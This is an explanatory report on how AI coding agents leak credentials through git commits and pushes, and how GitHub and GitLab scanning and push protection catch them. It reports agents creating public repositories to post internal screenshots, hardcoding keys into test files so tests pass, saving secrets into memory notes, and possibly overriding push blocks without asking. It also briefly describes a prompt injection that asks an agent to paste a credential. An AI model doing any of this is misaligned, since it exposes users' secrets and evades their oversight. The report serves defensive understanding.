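# Secrets committed and pushed by AI coding agents, and how well scanning and revocation catch them

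## How a secret gets from a developer's machine into a pushed commit

AI coding agents sometimes publish passwords, API keys and other credentials with the code they write. These agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, edit files and run commands to carry out programming tasks. Some of those commands record a change and upload it to a code host, most often GitHub. If the project is public and the upload includes a working key, anyone who finds the key can use it.

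Developers were committing secrets long before they had coding agents. *Secrets in AI-Generated Code* (2026), a guide from Endor Labs, which sells secret detection, reports that hard-coded credentials appeared every year from 2019 through 2024 in the list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses published by MITRE, a US nonprofit that catalogues them. Agents have renewed attention to the problem because they can do in seconds, often unwatched, what developers used to do by hand. Researchers and vendors disagree about whether agents leak more secrets than people do, and about where checks are most effective.

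### Secrets, and where developers keep them

A secret is a string that grants access to a system, such as a password, an access token, a private key, or an API key, which a program sends to an online service to show whose account it is using. Anyone who has a secret can usually use it. For example, a payment service will generally accept a working key from a stranger just as it would from the owner.

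Some secrets, called specific secrets, have a provider's recognisable format. GitGuardian, a company that sells secret scanning, gives the examples of "sk-" at the start of OpenAI keys and "ghu_" at the start of some GitHub tokens. Generic secrets have no standard format. A database password, for example, can be any string, so it can't be recognised from the string alone.

Companies define generic secrets differently. GitHub's *Clearer names for secret scanning detector types* (2026) separates provider secrets, which a particular service issues, from generic secrets, which belong to no provider. GitHub's *Supported secret scanning patterns* counts database connection strings as generic and puts passwords in another category, which GitHub searches for with AI models. GitGuardian's *Glossary* lists the string containing a MySQL database's address and password as a specific type, because the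 scanner can tell which product the string belongs to. Two companies can therefore find the same strings in the same code and report different shares of generic secrets.

A program needs its secrets while it runs. The quickest way to supply one is to type it into the source code, which developers call hardcoding, but then everyone with a copy of the code has the secret too. So developers commonly put secrets in .env, a plain text file in the project folder with one setting per line, which the program loads when it starts. Each developer and the live website can have a different .env while using the same code.

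The arrangement is safe only as long as the .env file stays out of the shared code. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, now advises against keeping secrets in any file inside the project folder, since AI tools can read them there. It recommends setting environment variables outside the project or using a vault, a service that stores secrets and provides them on request.

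### What git records and what it ignores

Most developers use Git to keep the history of a project. The project folder and its history together are called a repository. Git tracks only the files that someone has added to it, and the rest are called untracked.

A developer first stages files with `git add`, which selects what will go into the next saved version, called a commit. Running `git commit` then saves that version, with an author's name and a message, only on the developer's machine. Running `git push` sends it to the remote, the copy of the repository that the code host keeps. A push sends every commit that the remote lacks, so if a developer commits a password and deletes it in a second commit before pushing, the push still uploads the first commit, which contains the password.

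Careful developers stage files by name. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* advises against `git add .`, which stages everything new or changed in the current folder, and `git commit -a`, which commits every change to files that git already tracks. It recommends reviewing the staged changes with `git diff --cached` before committing.

Developers usually protect a .env file by listing it in .gitignore, so that `git add .` skips it. But according to the Git manual, an ignore rule has no effect on a file git already tracks. If a developer commits .env on the first day and adds the rule on the tenth, git keeps recording changes to the file until the developer runs `git rm --cached .env`. Even then, the earlier commits still contain the file.

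A .gitignore file is normally part of the repository, so it protects everyone who copies the project. Git also reads ignore rules that exist on only one machine, but those don't protect colleagues. Anthropic uses a machine-wide rule of this kind to keep one of Claude Code's settings files out of commits.

An ignore rule applies only to git. OWASP points out that AI tools read files directly from the disk, so an agent can open an ignored .env file and copy a key from it into an ordinary source file, which the rule won't keep out of a commit.

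### Why deleting the file does not help

Each commit preserves the project as it stood at that moment. Deleting .env and committing the deletion removes the file from the latest version, but anyone can still read it in earlier versions.

Some tools can rewrite a repository's history to remove the file, but GitHub warns that the old commits may survive in other people's clones (full copies of the repository), in forks (copies under other accounts on the host), in pages that GitHub has cached, and in pull requests (proposals to merge a change). A colleague with an old clone can bring the secret back by pulling and pushing as usual. The rewrite can also help an attacker who has an old clone, because comparing it with the new history shows exactly what the owner wanted to hide.

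Forks make a pushed secret especially hard to remove. Leon, writing for the scanning company Truffle Security in *Anyone can Access Deleted and Private Repository Data on GitHub*, explains that GitHub stores a repository and all its forks as one network. A commit pushed to any of them stays readable through the others, even after the owner deletes the repository it came from. Reading it requires the commit's identifier, a long hexadecimal string, but GitHub accepts as few as the first four characters if no other commit shares them, and four characters allow only 65,536 combinations. A public archive of GitHub activity also lists identifiers.

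Leon looked at three often-forked repositories of a large AI company and found 40 working API keys in deleted forks. Three hand-picked repositories are not enough to establish how common this is, but deleting the forks had not protected those keys. In another case, a large technology company committed an employee's private key and immediately deleted the whole repository, but Leon could still read the key through a fork.

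For this reason, GitHub tells users to revoke the credential first, so that it stops working at the service that issued it. GitHub says cleaning the history may not be worth the trouble after that.

### What a coding agent does with git

An agent on a developer's machine uses the developer's own git installation. According to *Claude Code Git & Source Control*, a guide from DeployHQ, which sells deployment tools, the user asks for a commit in plain English and Claude Code runs ordinary git commands under the user's git configuration. Users often don't ask for the push separately. For example, one sample instruction published by Anthropic for fixing a reported bug ends by telling the agent to write a commit message, push, and open a pull request.

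The agent also has the developer's access. Git records the name and email address from the developer's configuration in each commit, and it can store the developer's login for the host. In the example on the manual page for Git's credential cache, Git prompts for a username and password on the first push and reuses them for a push five minutes later. An agent's push can use the stored login in the same way. The host accepts the valid login and records the push under the developer's account, and nothing in the login indicates that a program ran the command.

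*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Newcastle University, sorts the use of coding tools into six levels of autonomy. At L3, the agent runs commands while a person supervises and approves individual commands or risky steps. At L4, the person reviews only the finished result, such as a pull request. A pull request exists only after a push, so although the reviewer may spot a .env file in it, the secret is already on the code host.

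Claude Code users can require approval for every `git push` or choose a mode in which the agent runs everything without asking. According to Anthropic's *Settings reference*, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox (a restricted environment that limits what a command can reach) unless the user turns one on, and even sandboxed commands can read credential files by default.

### The marks an agent leaves on a commit

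The login does not distinguish the agent from the developer, so anyone counting agent-assisted commits has to look for two main kinds of marks in the commits themselves.

A commit made with a coding agent may have a line at the end of its message that begins "Co-Authored-By" and gives a name and an email address. GitHub displays the name as an extra author, as its *Creating a commit with multiple authors or on behalf of an organization* explains. Claude Code adds the line by default, naming the model that made the commit. Because the line is only text, anyone can type or delete it. VelvetShark, a developer's blog, gives the one-line setting that turns it off in Claude Code. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Commit Attribution*, describes a similar Codex setting that lets users reword the line or leave it blank.

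The other mark is a bot account. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) explains that commits by Copilot's agent, which runs on GitHub's servers, list Copilot as the author and the person who assigned the task as the co-author, and link to the session log. The agent also signs its commits cryptographically (GitHub, *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits*, 2026), which makes this mark much harder to fake. Because a cloud agent like this starts from the host's copy of the project, it can't read an untracked .env file on a developer's laptop.

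Counts of agent-assisted commits therefore include only marked commits. Unmarked ones fall into the supposedly human group that researchers use for comparison. The mark also doesn't show who supplied the secret. A commit with Claude's name on it may contain a key that the developer typed in earlier.

### One leak, step by step

Take an invented example. A developer is building a booking site for a small hotel. The project folder holds the code and an untracked .env file with two lines, a key for a payment service that starts with the provider's fixed prefix, and a database password. There is no .gitignore. The repository on GitHub is public. The developer asks an agent to add a contact form and publish the change, and the agent writes the form, tests it, and runs three commands:

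```
git add .
git commit -m "Add contact form"
git push
```

The first command stages the form and also the .env file, because no rule excludes it. The second saves both in a commit. The third uploads the commit, which makes the two secrets public. Every command worked as documented, and the commit message mentions only a contact form.

There are three places where a check could have caught this.

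Before the commit, the secrets are only on the developer's machine. A pre-commit hook, a script that git runs before it records a commit, can search the staged files for secrets and stop the commit if it finds any. A secret caught here does little harm, since the developer can unstage the file and nobody else has seen it.

During a push, the host can inspect the incoming commits and reject the push if it finds secrets. GitHub calls this push protection. The developer then has to remove the secrets from the commit that added them. Deleting .env in a later commit isn't enough, because the earlier commit still contains them.

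After the push, a scanner can still find the secrets on the host and raise an alert. Removing the file no longer undoes the leak because somebody may have copied it, so the developer has to revoke the payment key and change the database password.

A scanner that looks for known formats would recognise the payment key by its prefix but could easily miss the database password.

### Precision and recall

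A scanner's precision is the share of its alerts that point to real secrets, and its recall is the share of real secrets that it finds.

Suppose a repository contains ten secrets, four specific and six generic. A scanner that looks only for known formats raises four alerts, all correct, so its precision is 100 percent and its recall is 40 percent (4 out of 10). A broader scanner also flags any random-looking string that the code assigns to a variable with a name like "secret". It raises 30 alerts and finds nine of the ten secrets. Recall rises to 90 percent, but precision falls to 30 percent (9 out of 30), and the developer has to look through 21 false alarms, perhaps checksums or dummy values in tests.

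The broader scanner may be tolerable after a push, when somebody can work through a list of its findings. It is much harder to justify as a check that blocks the push, since seven out of ten blocks would be false alarms.

Recall figures depend on which secrets the scanner's maker counts. GitGuardian's *Specific vs generic detectors* credits specific detectors with high precision and high recall, but this claim covers only the type of secret each detector targets. The cautious scanner in the example finds all four specific secrets, a recall of 100 percent by that count, but misses more than half of the secrets in the repository. Recall is also harder to measure than precision. Anyone can measure precision by checking the alerts for mistakes, but measuring recall requires a full list of the secrets that were there, and no such list exists for millions of public repositories.

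## Two explanations of the leaks: the agent's habits, or the developer's choices

In 2025, commits that credited Claude Code as a co-author leaked secrets at about twice the rate of public GitHub commits in general, according to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). One common explanation is that agents add leaks of their own by staging files carelessly, copying keys into code and writing down things that a person would keep out of a file. The other is that agents do what their users ask, and more secrets leak because more people are publishing more code with less care.

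If agents' habits cause the leaks, Anthropic and its competitors can reduce them by changing the agents, but that won't help much if developers' choices are the cause.

### Staging everything at once

When an agent runs `git add .`, it can stage files that it created minutes earlier and that the developer has never seen. The project's existing ignore rules may not cover these files.

*Prevent Claude Code from Leaking Secrets*, a page that offers a script for blocking commits that contain secrets, describes a user's report of such a leak. While reorganising a project's code, Claude Code ran `git add .`, which staged a new configuration file containing API keys, and the commit went to a public repository. According to the page, Claude Code often stages files this way, but no count is given.

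Developers run `git add .` too, so the command alone is weak evidence that agents' habits cause the leaks. The evidence is stronger when an agent publishes something on its own initiative, and the best example involves screenshots rather than credentials. Developers often ask an agent to prove that a fix to a program's interface works, but GitHub accepts image uploads in pull requests only through the browser, and agents work from the command line. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that researchers at Glow Labs found some agents got around this by posting the screenshots in public repositories.

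Glow Labs counted more than 13,000 internal images from developers at over 300 organisations. At one manufacturer, an agent created a public repository in the developer's personal GitHub account and posted screenshots of a customer's billing records there. The company's security team didn't notice, because the repository was outside the company's GitHub organisation. When Glow Labs then reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code, the agent couldn't attach two screenshots from a private repository, so it created a public one to hold them.

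Some developers had made it easier for agents to leak images. About a third of the affected organisations had people running gitshot, a tool that publishes screenshots for code reviews, although at several large organisations the agent found the tool itself. An agent that solves a problem by making something public could expose a key in the same way, but Glow Labs reported leaked images, not credentials.

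### Writing a working key into the code

Suppose a developer asks an agent to connect a program to a payment service. According to Docker, which sells tools for running programs in isolated containers, the agent will read the project's .env file to find the name of the service's key, and so will read the key too. The key is then part of the text the model works from. If a test fails because the program can't find the key, the agent can make the test pass by typing the key into the test file.

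Hiding .env from the agent may not be enough, because developers' machines hold many copies of the same secrets. GitGuardian analysed data that the Shai-Hulud 2 malware had collected from 6,943 machines. On average, each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, such as shell profiles and tool caches. More than half of the machines were automated build servers, so the average is not specific to laptops.

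Knostic, a security company, reports that Claude Code put a key for Google's Gemini service in a test file and pushed the file to a branch of the project. The key belonged to Knostic's chief executive, Gadi Evron, who was working in an isolated test environment that contained a real key. This is a single case, and Knostic sells a product meant to stop such incidents.

*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examines more cases, about 170 failures in which an agent appeared to have done its job but left the code insecure. In ten of them (5.9 percent), the agent had typed a signing key, token or password into the code. This is a share of failures, not of all the code the agents wrote, so it isn't a leak rate, but the cases show that agents hardcode secrets themselves. Even a password that the agent made up is dangerous if the program goes live with it, since anyone who can read the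 code can use it.

Agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend what an agent can do, provide a larger sample. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled 17,022 skills from an online marketplace and found hardcoded credentials in 107. In 72 percent of those cases, the commit messages showed signs of AI assistance, such as references to Copilot, Claude or ChatGPT. They suggest that coding assistants may be spreading insecure patterns at scale.

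The 72 percent figure means little without the same figure for skills that contain no credentials, because people who write add-ons for AI agents probably use AI agents to write them. If 72 percent of skills without credentials also mention an AI tool, the finding isn't evidence against agents.

Developers can tell an agent never to hardcode a key, but Jha and colleagues conclude from their review of the research that prompting alone does not reliably change what models generate. They also note that no good benchmarks measure how often secrets leak under realistic development conditions. This is one reason much of the evidence against agents still consists of individual incidents.

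### Filling in MCP configuration files

Many agents connect to outside tools, such as a database or a design program, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that dates from November 2024. A program called an MCP server sits between the agent and the tool, and the user lists the servers in a configuration file. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a paper proposing a safer way for agents to log in, cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers. Of these, 88 percent required credentials, and 53 percent relied on API keys or personal access tokens that stay the same until somebody replaces them. Only 8.5 percent used OAuth, in which the user approves access and the program receives a limited token.

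The easiest place to put a key is in the configuration file, and setup guides often tell users to do so. GitGuardian found that the quickstart pages of popular MCP servers include the key in the command that starts the server, as in `--figma-api-key=YOUR-KEY`, or as a setting elsewhere in the same file. Examples for the Postgres database contain a full connection string, with username and password. If the developer commits the configuration file with the rest of the project, the commit will include the key.

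GitGuardian found 24,008 unique secrets in MCP-related configuration files on public GitHub in 2025. It confirmed that 2,117 of them, or 8.8 percent, worked when it detected them. Some of the others may also have worked, because GitGuardian has no way to test many types of secret.

These numbers don't separate the files that agents filled in from the ones that developers filled in. An agent that follows the official guide exactly and a developer who copies the example in a hurry produce the same file. The guide writers deserve part of the blame in both cases. Still, the files exist only because people want to connect AI systems to their tools, so the spread of agents has created a new place for secrets to leak from, whoever types them in.

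### Instruction files, memory files and notes

Coding agents read an instruction file at the start of each session, such as CLAUDE.md for Claude Code or GEMINI.md for Google's Gemini CLI. Developers write a project's rules for the agent in these text files and commonly commit them with the code.

*The New .env*, by the security company Radware, measures how often these files contain credentials. Radware collected about 100,000 instruction files of nine types from about 45,000 public repositories and searched them with a deliberately loose pattern, which flagged 24,441 files. An AI model, Claude Haiku, then read each flagged file and sorted the matches into real credentials, weak ones (such as a password for a test database) and false alarms. Radware's researchers checked by hand everything the model had classed as real or weak.

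The final sample contained about 100 real credentials and about 300 weak ones, in 381 repositories belonging to 354 owners. Of the credentials that could be tested without cost or side effects, 60 percent still worked.

| Instruction file | Real credentials | Weak credentials | Files scanned | Real ones per file scanned | Real and weak ones per file scanned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGENT.md | 24 | 75 | 14,289 | 0.17% | 0.69% |
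| QWEN.md | 3 | 30 | 5,000 | 0.06% | 0.66% |
| Copilot instructions | 8 | 71 | 15,000 | 0.05% | 0.53% |
| GEMINI.md | 62 | 80 | 29,609 | 0.21% | 0.48% |

Radware's summary gives the rate as about 0.7 percent for one common file type (AGENT.md), but that includes the weak credentials. Counting only the real ones, the rate is under 0.2 percent for AGENT.md and about 0.1 percent across all nine file types.

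The true number could be much higher. Radware rechecked 120 matches that the model had dismissed and found no real secrets, so the model's error rate on dismissals is probably below 3 percent. But the model dismissed roughly 24,000 files, so an error rate of even 2 percent would mean nearly 500 missed files, more than the study found in total. Radware describes its numbers as lower bounds.

Agents also write secrets into their own notes. Some instruction files in Radware's sample had a section headed "Gemini Added Memories", in which the agent had recorded an API key for future sessions. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reports that Apiiro, another security company, found secrets in agents' memory files, chat transcripts, and handoff and deployment notes that developers had committed to GitHub. GitGuardian found more than 180 secrets in public workspaces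 of OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant. One of the secrets gave access to a healthcare company's entire internal documentation.

This is probably the best evidence that agents add leaks of their own. A developer who pastes a password into a chat may expect it to disappear when the session ends, but the agent may save it in a file in the project folder, and the next `git add .` will stage it. The developer supplied the password but didn't decide to save it to a file.

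### The argument that people decide

GitGuardian, whose figures critics of coding agents often quote, attributes the leaks mainly to developers' choices. It argues in its report that developers remain in control of the commit and can override the agent's suggestions, ignore its warnings or tell it to include a key. It concludes that leaked secrets "ultimately reflect human decisions", whether the cause is oversight, time pressure or a deliberate shortcut. In a separate article, GitGuardian cautions against treating Claude Code's higher leak rate as a failure of the tool, since developers still choose what to push.

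Anthropic has made a similar argument about Claude Code, which saves commands that a user has permanently approved in a settings file. Many of these files have ended up on GitHub with secrets in them. iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets* reports that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, argued that people had created the exposed files by hand. GitGuardian disputes this.

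Radware also blames people. Its researchers traced each leaked line to the commit that introduced it and looked for signs of AI authorship. Only 10 to 16 percent of those commits had any, depending on how strictly Radware counted. Radware concludes that developers mostly pasted in their own keys to get the agent working and forgot to remove them. It repeatedly found notes on fixing an "API key invalid" error that showed a placeholder next to a working key, with a comment marking the working key as the real one. In two-thirds of the repositories, the key appeared in none of the project's other documentation, which suggests that developers are careless with these files in particular.

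GitGuardian's data on private code is consistent with this. In 2025 it found at least one hardcoded secret in 32.2 percent of the internal repositories it monitored, against 5.6 percent of public ones. It attributes the gap to developers taking less care where they think outsiders can't look. An instruction file can feel private in the same way, because the developer is writing to an assistant.

However, Radware's authorship figure, like the 72 percent in the study of skills, lacks a baseline. Without knowing what share of all commits to these files shows signs of AI authorship, nobody can say whether 10 to 16 percent is low. If a developer lets an agent write the file and then commits it by hand, the commit may show no sign of AI authorship. The study's nine file types also leave out CLAUDE.md, the instruction file for Claude Code, which signs its commits by default.

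GitGuardian's argument has a different problem. It shows who is responsible for a leak but not what caused it. An employer could reasonably hold a developer responsible for choosing to let an agent commit and push without supervision. But the developer never chose to publish the leaked key, and a more careful agent might not have published it.

### Newcomers, more services and larger changes

The case for human causes rests on three changes in how people make software, as well as on who gives the final approval. Each change could raise the leak rate even if agents handled secrets well.

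Many people who publish code are new to it. The number of active developers on public GitHub grew by 33 percent in 2025, to nearly 22.8 million. According to a GitHub report quoted by GitGuardian, 80 percent of new developers on GitHub use Copilot in their first week. A beginner may not know that a .env file needs an ignore rule, or that a deleted file stays in the Git history. If beginners are especially likely to use agents, agent-assisted commits will contain more beginners' mistakes.

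Projects also use more outside services than before, and each one needs a key. GitGuardian found 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, 81 percent more than in 2024. Leaks of keys for Supabase, a database service popular with people who build software with AI, rose by 992 percent. Help Net Security's *29 million leaked secrets in 2025* (2026) reports that leaks of keys for OpenRouter, which gives access to many AI models through one account, grew more than 48-fold. It attributes the problem to credentials multiplying as people produce code faster, not to one unusually careless assistant. Some of the growth may come from better detection, though, since GitGuardian added 105 detectors for specific types of secret in 2025, many for AI services.

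The third change is that reviewers have more to read. From April 2025, commits made with Claude Code had about twice as many lines as other commits, on average. GitGuardian's report contradicts itself on whether this lasted. It says in one place that the sizes had evened out by the end of the year, and in another that Claude Code's commits remained consistently larger. A key is easier to miss in a change of 600 lines than in one of 30, especially if the reviewer didn't write any of them.

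*From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) examines how developers review AI-written code. The researchers interviewed 15 professional developers, then watched 14 of them work on a programming task with Gemini CLI. The developers chose whether to add a feature, set up a new project or fix a bug. The instructions didn't mention security, so that the researchers could see whether the developers would raise it themselves.

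None of the 14 mentioned security in their first prompt, even though they had just been interviewed about it. Only two caught security problems that the task hadn't pointed out. One noticed that the agent's code would let any user edit anyone else's profile, and the other asked the agent whether any security concerns remained. The other 12 either didn't check or were satisfied with code that had unfixed vulnerabilities.

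In the interviews, one developer admitted to becoming lazy with AI tools and no longer reading the code line by line. Another said hardcoded API keys were one of the clearest signs of insecure code but easy to miss in a quick review. A third said that "security vulnerabilities come from people, not from the tools".

Bappy and colleagues disagree with that developer, arguing that the problem lies more in how companies design and introduce these tools than in ignorance or carelessness. A developer describes a function, the agent writes it, and nothing in the process prompts either of them to think about security. Bappy and colleagues cite an experiment in which security prompts and warnings made developers less likely to use insecure AI-generated code. If changing the tool can change what developers do, it is too simple to attribute a leak to the developer's choice alone.

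The study also gives some reason to doubt that inexperience explains the leaks. The developer who spotted the profile problem had been working for about two years, and more experienced colleagues missed flaws in their own sessions. Participants who started their careers before AI tools became common didn't do reliably better or worse than those who started after. But all of them were professionals, so the study can't show how someone who has never programmed before would handle a key. It was also small, had no comparison group working without AI, and didn't measure leaked secrets.

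### What each explanation predicts

Either explanation could account for a higher leak rate in agent-assisted commits. Suppose small commits leak 10 secrets per thousand commits and large ones leak 20, no matter who writes them. Developers working alone make 800 small commits and 200 large ones, and leak 12 secrets. Developers working with agents make 200 small commits and 800 large ones, and leak 18. The agent-assisted commits leak 50 percent more secrets only because more of them are large.

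Differences in developers' experience can also make agents look worse than they are, if beginners both leak secrets and use agents more often.

Researchers can compare agent and human commits of the same size by developers of similar experience. That comparison shows only whether agents handle secrets worse than people do. Even if they don't, agents could still raise the total number of leaks by encouraging larger commits or helping more people publish code.

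Agent-assisted commits should still leak secrets more often than other commits of equal size by equally experienced developers if agents add leaks of their own, but not if the leaks come from developers' choices.

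## Blocking the secret when it is pushed

A code host can block a pushed secret before it appears in a public repository. GitHub and GitLab both offer this check and run it on their own servers, so developers don't have to install anything. A pre-commit hook works only on machines where somebody has installed it. The server's check also works the same way whether a developer or an agent pushes the code.

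Havens (2026) makes GitHub's case in *Secret protection must scale with software*, arguing that the tools that let developers create more software should also do more of the work of protecting it. However, even a check that developers don't have to install can be switched off or overridden, and it can only stop the secrets it recognises.

### From a paid option to the default

GitHub launched push protection in April 2022 for customers of Advanced Security, its paid security package. Until then it had looked for secrets only after they were pushed, and had found more than 200,000 in its customers' private repositories.

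A year later GitHub made the feature free for public repositories. GitHub's *Push protection is generally available, and free for all public repositories* reports that the feature prevented 17,000 potential leaks during the trial period and saved over 95,000 hours of clean-up, or about five and a half hours per leak.

Somebody still had to turn on push protection for each repository. By August 2023, only a quarter of the public repositories that used GitHub's secret scanning also used it, according to GitHub's *Enhanced push protection features for developers and organizations*. GitHub then let users turn on protection for their own pushes to any public repository, so they no longer depended on the repository's administrator.

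In February 2024, GitHub turned on push protection by default for everyone pushing to public repositories. GitHub's *Keeping secrets out of public repositories* reports that the company had found over a million leaked secrets in public repositories in the first eight weeks of that year.

GitHub regularly adds to the list of secrets that it blocks by default, most recently in its *Secret scanning coverage updates* (2026). Sources differ on how many types the list includes. *GitHub adds 37 new secret detectors in March*, an article on DevOps.com, gives 39 token types as of March 2026, while Truffle Security says push protection covers more than 200. The lower figure may be the number GitHub added rather than the total.

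### What happens when GitHub blocks a push

In the invented hotel booking site example, an agent commits a contact form along with a .env file that holds a payment key and a database password. When the agent runs `git push`, GitHub scans the incoming commits before accepting them. If the developer has set git to push several branches at once, the scan covers all of them, so GitHub warns that a secret on a branch the developer didn't mean to push can block the push.

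The payment key has a recognisable format, so GitHub rejects the whole push, including the contact form. Microsoft's training page *Examine GitHub Push Protection* shows a sample rejection message for a key from the payment company Stripe. The message gives the type of secret and the first characters of the key, then offers the choice of removing the secret from the commits or requesting a bypass with a justification. The command line shows up to five secrets at a time, so a developer who has committed more than five won't see them all in the first message.

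A developer can remove a secret from the latest commit by amending it, but has to rewrite the history to remove it from an earlier one. GitLab's *Secret push protection* describes how to do this with git's rebase command, which replays a series of commits and can pause at each one. The developer marks every commit that contains the secret, then deletes the secret and amends the commit at each pause. The push will not go through until the secret is gone from every commit.

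This is tedious, but much better than cleaning up after a leak. The commits haven't entered the repository, so nobody could have copied the key from there, and the developer can keep using it.

The database password has no standard format, so it didn't trigger the block. If the agent then removes the whole .env file from the commit, the password stays private too. But if the agent deletes only the line with the payment key, the second push will succeed and publish the password.

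### Why GitHub blocks only some secrets

GitHub blocks pushes only for patterns that produce few false alarms, because a mistaken block interrupts a developer's work. After several mistaken blocks, a developer may well override a correct one without reading it.

Some patterns therefore raise alerts but don't block the push. *push protection*, an instruction file for coding agents, states that push protection excludes patterns with many false alarms and may not support older token formats. Organisations can write their own patterns and turn on blocking for them.

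Google keys are hard to block by their prefix. A key for Google Maps, which websites publish openly, starts with the same characters as a key for Gemini, which a stranger could use to run up a large bill. A rule that blocked the prefix would stop many harmless pushes. According to Cybernews' *Public GitHub code reveals a major issue*, Truffle Security found that just over half of the working credentials in a huge archive of public code were of types that GitHub doesn't block by default. Besides Google keys, these included private keys and database connection strings, which GitHub blocks only if an organisation opts in.

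GitHub is now trying to extend blocking to passwords. It introduced AI detection of passwords in 2024 but excluded them from push protection, so developers got an alert only after the push (*Secret scanning detects generic passwords with AI (public beta)*, 2024). In October 2026, GitHub announced a faster model that can run while the developer waits for the push.

Help Net Security's *GitHub adopts cheaper AI model to catch secrets developers leave in code* (2026) describes GitHub's new system for blocking secrets. Pattern matching first picks out strings that might be credentials. ModernBERT, a small language model that GitHub has trained for the task, then scores each string based on its context, including the file path, variable names and nearby code. A random string is probably a secret if it is assigned to `db_password`, but probably not if it appears in a list of file checksums. GitHub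 blocks the push if the score is above a threshold.

The model can assess a batch of strings in under two milliseconds. In a test on public code, the new system had 13 percent higher precision and 19 percent higher recall than the large language model it replaced. These are relative improvements, so without the starting figures they don't show how many of the new blocks will be false alarms. GitHub ran the test on scanning after the push, where a mistake does less harm.

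Many people who might benefit from the feature won't get it. According to GitHub's *Purpose-built model for leaked secret detection* (2026), it began in private preview and is meant for organisations that pay for GitHub's security products. An administrator must enable it, and each check can use paid credits even if it blocks nothing. A beginner who publishes a hobby project from a free account still gets a check that looks only for secrets in known formats.

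### What an agent can do with the rejection

A coding agent reads the output of the commands it runs, so it gets the same rejection message a developer would. The message is fairly useful to the agent. GitLab's, for example, gives the commit, file, line number and type of secret. The agent can then edit the commits and push again, perhaps before the developer has noticed the problem.

GitHub has also built the check into its MCP server, which agents can use instead of git commands. Since August 2025, GitHub has scanned everything that agents send through this server to public repositories, and it describes the responses as "agent-usable". The scanning is partly meant to defend against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read. For example, a comment on a public project might tell the agent to paste a credential into its reply. In repositories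 with GitHub's paid protection, the server can also scan code during the agent's session, before anything is committed. This feature became fully available in May 2026.

The rejection message also mentions the override, which is a concern if the user has told the agent to publish a change without saying how to handle obstacles. On GitHub, overriding a block involves opening a web page and clicking a button, according to *About push protection from the command line*, a copy of GitHub's instructions. An agent that works only from the command line would normally have to involve the developer. GitLab's override doesn't need a web page, so an agent could use it without asking the developer.

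GitHub seems to expect agents to read its announcements. In its October 2026 notice, it states that agents shouldn't turn on features that cost credits, or change policies or budgets, without explicit authorisation. This may influence a well-behaved agent, but the permissions on the agent's account determine what it can do.

### Who can override a block

GitHub offers user-level push protection, which is tied to a person's account, and repository-level push protection, which is tied to the project. The two leave very different records when someone overrides a block. According to GitHub's documentation, repository-level protection is off until an administrator enables it.

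| | GitHub, user level | GitHub, repository level | GitLab secret push protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls it | The user; on by default | Administrators; off by default | Project maintainers, owners or security managers |
| What it covers | The user's pushes to public repositories | Pushes to that repository | Pushes to that project |
| Cost | Free | Free for public repositories, paid for private ones | Paid (Ultimate tier) |
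| Who can override it | The user, without giving a reason | Anyone with write access, with a reason, unless the organisation requires approval | The person pushing |
| Record of the override | No alert | Alert, audit log entry and email | Audit log entry |

At repository level, the alert depends on the reason the developer chooses for bypassing the block. If the developer promises to fix the problem later, GitHub opens an alert. If the developer says the secret is a false positive or is used in tests, GitHub creates an alert already marked as resolved. A security team that works through only open alerts will therefore miss a working key that a developer has labelled as test data, though the team could still find it in the audit log. GitHub also emails owners, security managers and administrators, but only if they have chosen to watch the repository.

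An organisation can tighten this by naming reviewers who must approve each override. Of the three arrangements, only this one has a second person look at the secret before the push goes through.

Since March 2026, administrators have been able to exempt particular roles, teams and apps in a single repository from the check. GitHub looks up the exemption at each push.

User-level protection relies on the person about to push the secret. Someone who overrides a block on their own public project doesn't have to give a reason, and the override triggers no alert unless the repository has its own protection. Users can also turn off user-level protection.

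Some secrets get through without anyone overriding the block. If the scan takes too long, GitHub accepts the push and scans it afterwards, when the secret is in the repository. GitHub also doesn't block a secret that already has an alert in the same repository, which is reasonable because the secret has leaked there before.

### Bots, apps and agents that run on GitHub

An agent on a developer's laptop pushes as that developer, so the developer's user-level protection covers it. It is less clear whether that protection covers bots and apps that push under their own identities.

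Repository-level protection appears to cover pushes by apps, because GitHub lets administrators exempt apps, which would be unnecessary if it didn't check their pushes. User-level protection may not cover them, because GitHub describes it as a setting on a person's account. An organisation that lets bots push code would be unwise to depend on user-level protection.

Exempting apps also carries some risk. The DevOps.com article suggests that automated build accounts may need exemptions, since a block can halt a process that nobody is watching. But if the same account also runs a coding agent, the agent's commits will go through unchecked too.

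*GitHub Doubles Down on Agentic Workflows*, a developer's blog post, reports that GitHub's Copilot coding agent scans its work for secrets, insecure code and vulnerable dependencies before it opens a pull request, and that users don't have to buy the security package to get the code scanning. GitHub's *Periodic code scanning of inactive repositories* says security validation is now also generally available for other companies' agents, including Claude and Codex, when they work directly in GitHub repositories.

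This puts the most scanning where local secrets are least exposed, since a cloud agent can't read an untracked .env file on a developer's laptop. An agent running on the laptop can read that file, but this arrangement doesn't make it scan its work before pushing.

### GitLab's check, and its rule against file names

GitLab's secret push protection works much like GitHub's. GitLab says it chose only high-confidence patterns, to keep delays and false alarms down.

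GitLab protects fewer people because it has no free default protection for public projects. The feature requires an Ultimate subscription, and somebody has to turn it on for each project or group of projects. On servers that customers run themselves, an administrator has to allow it first.

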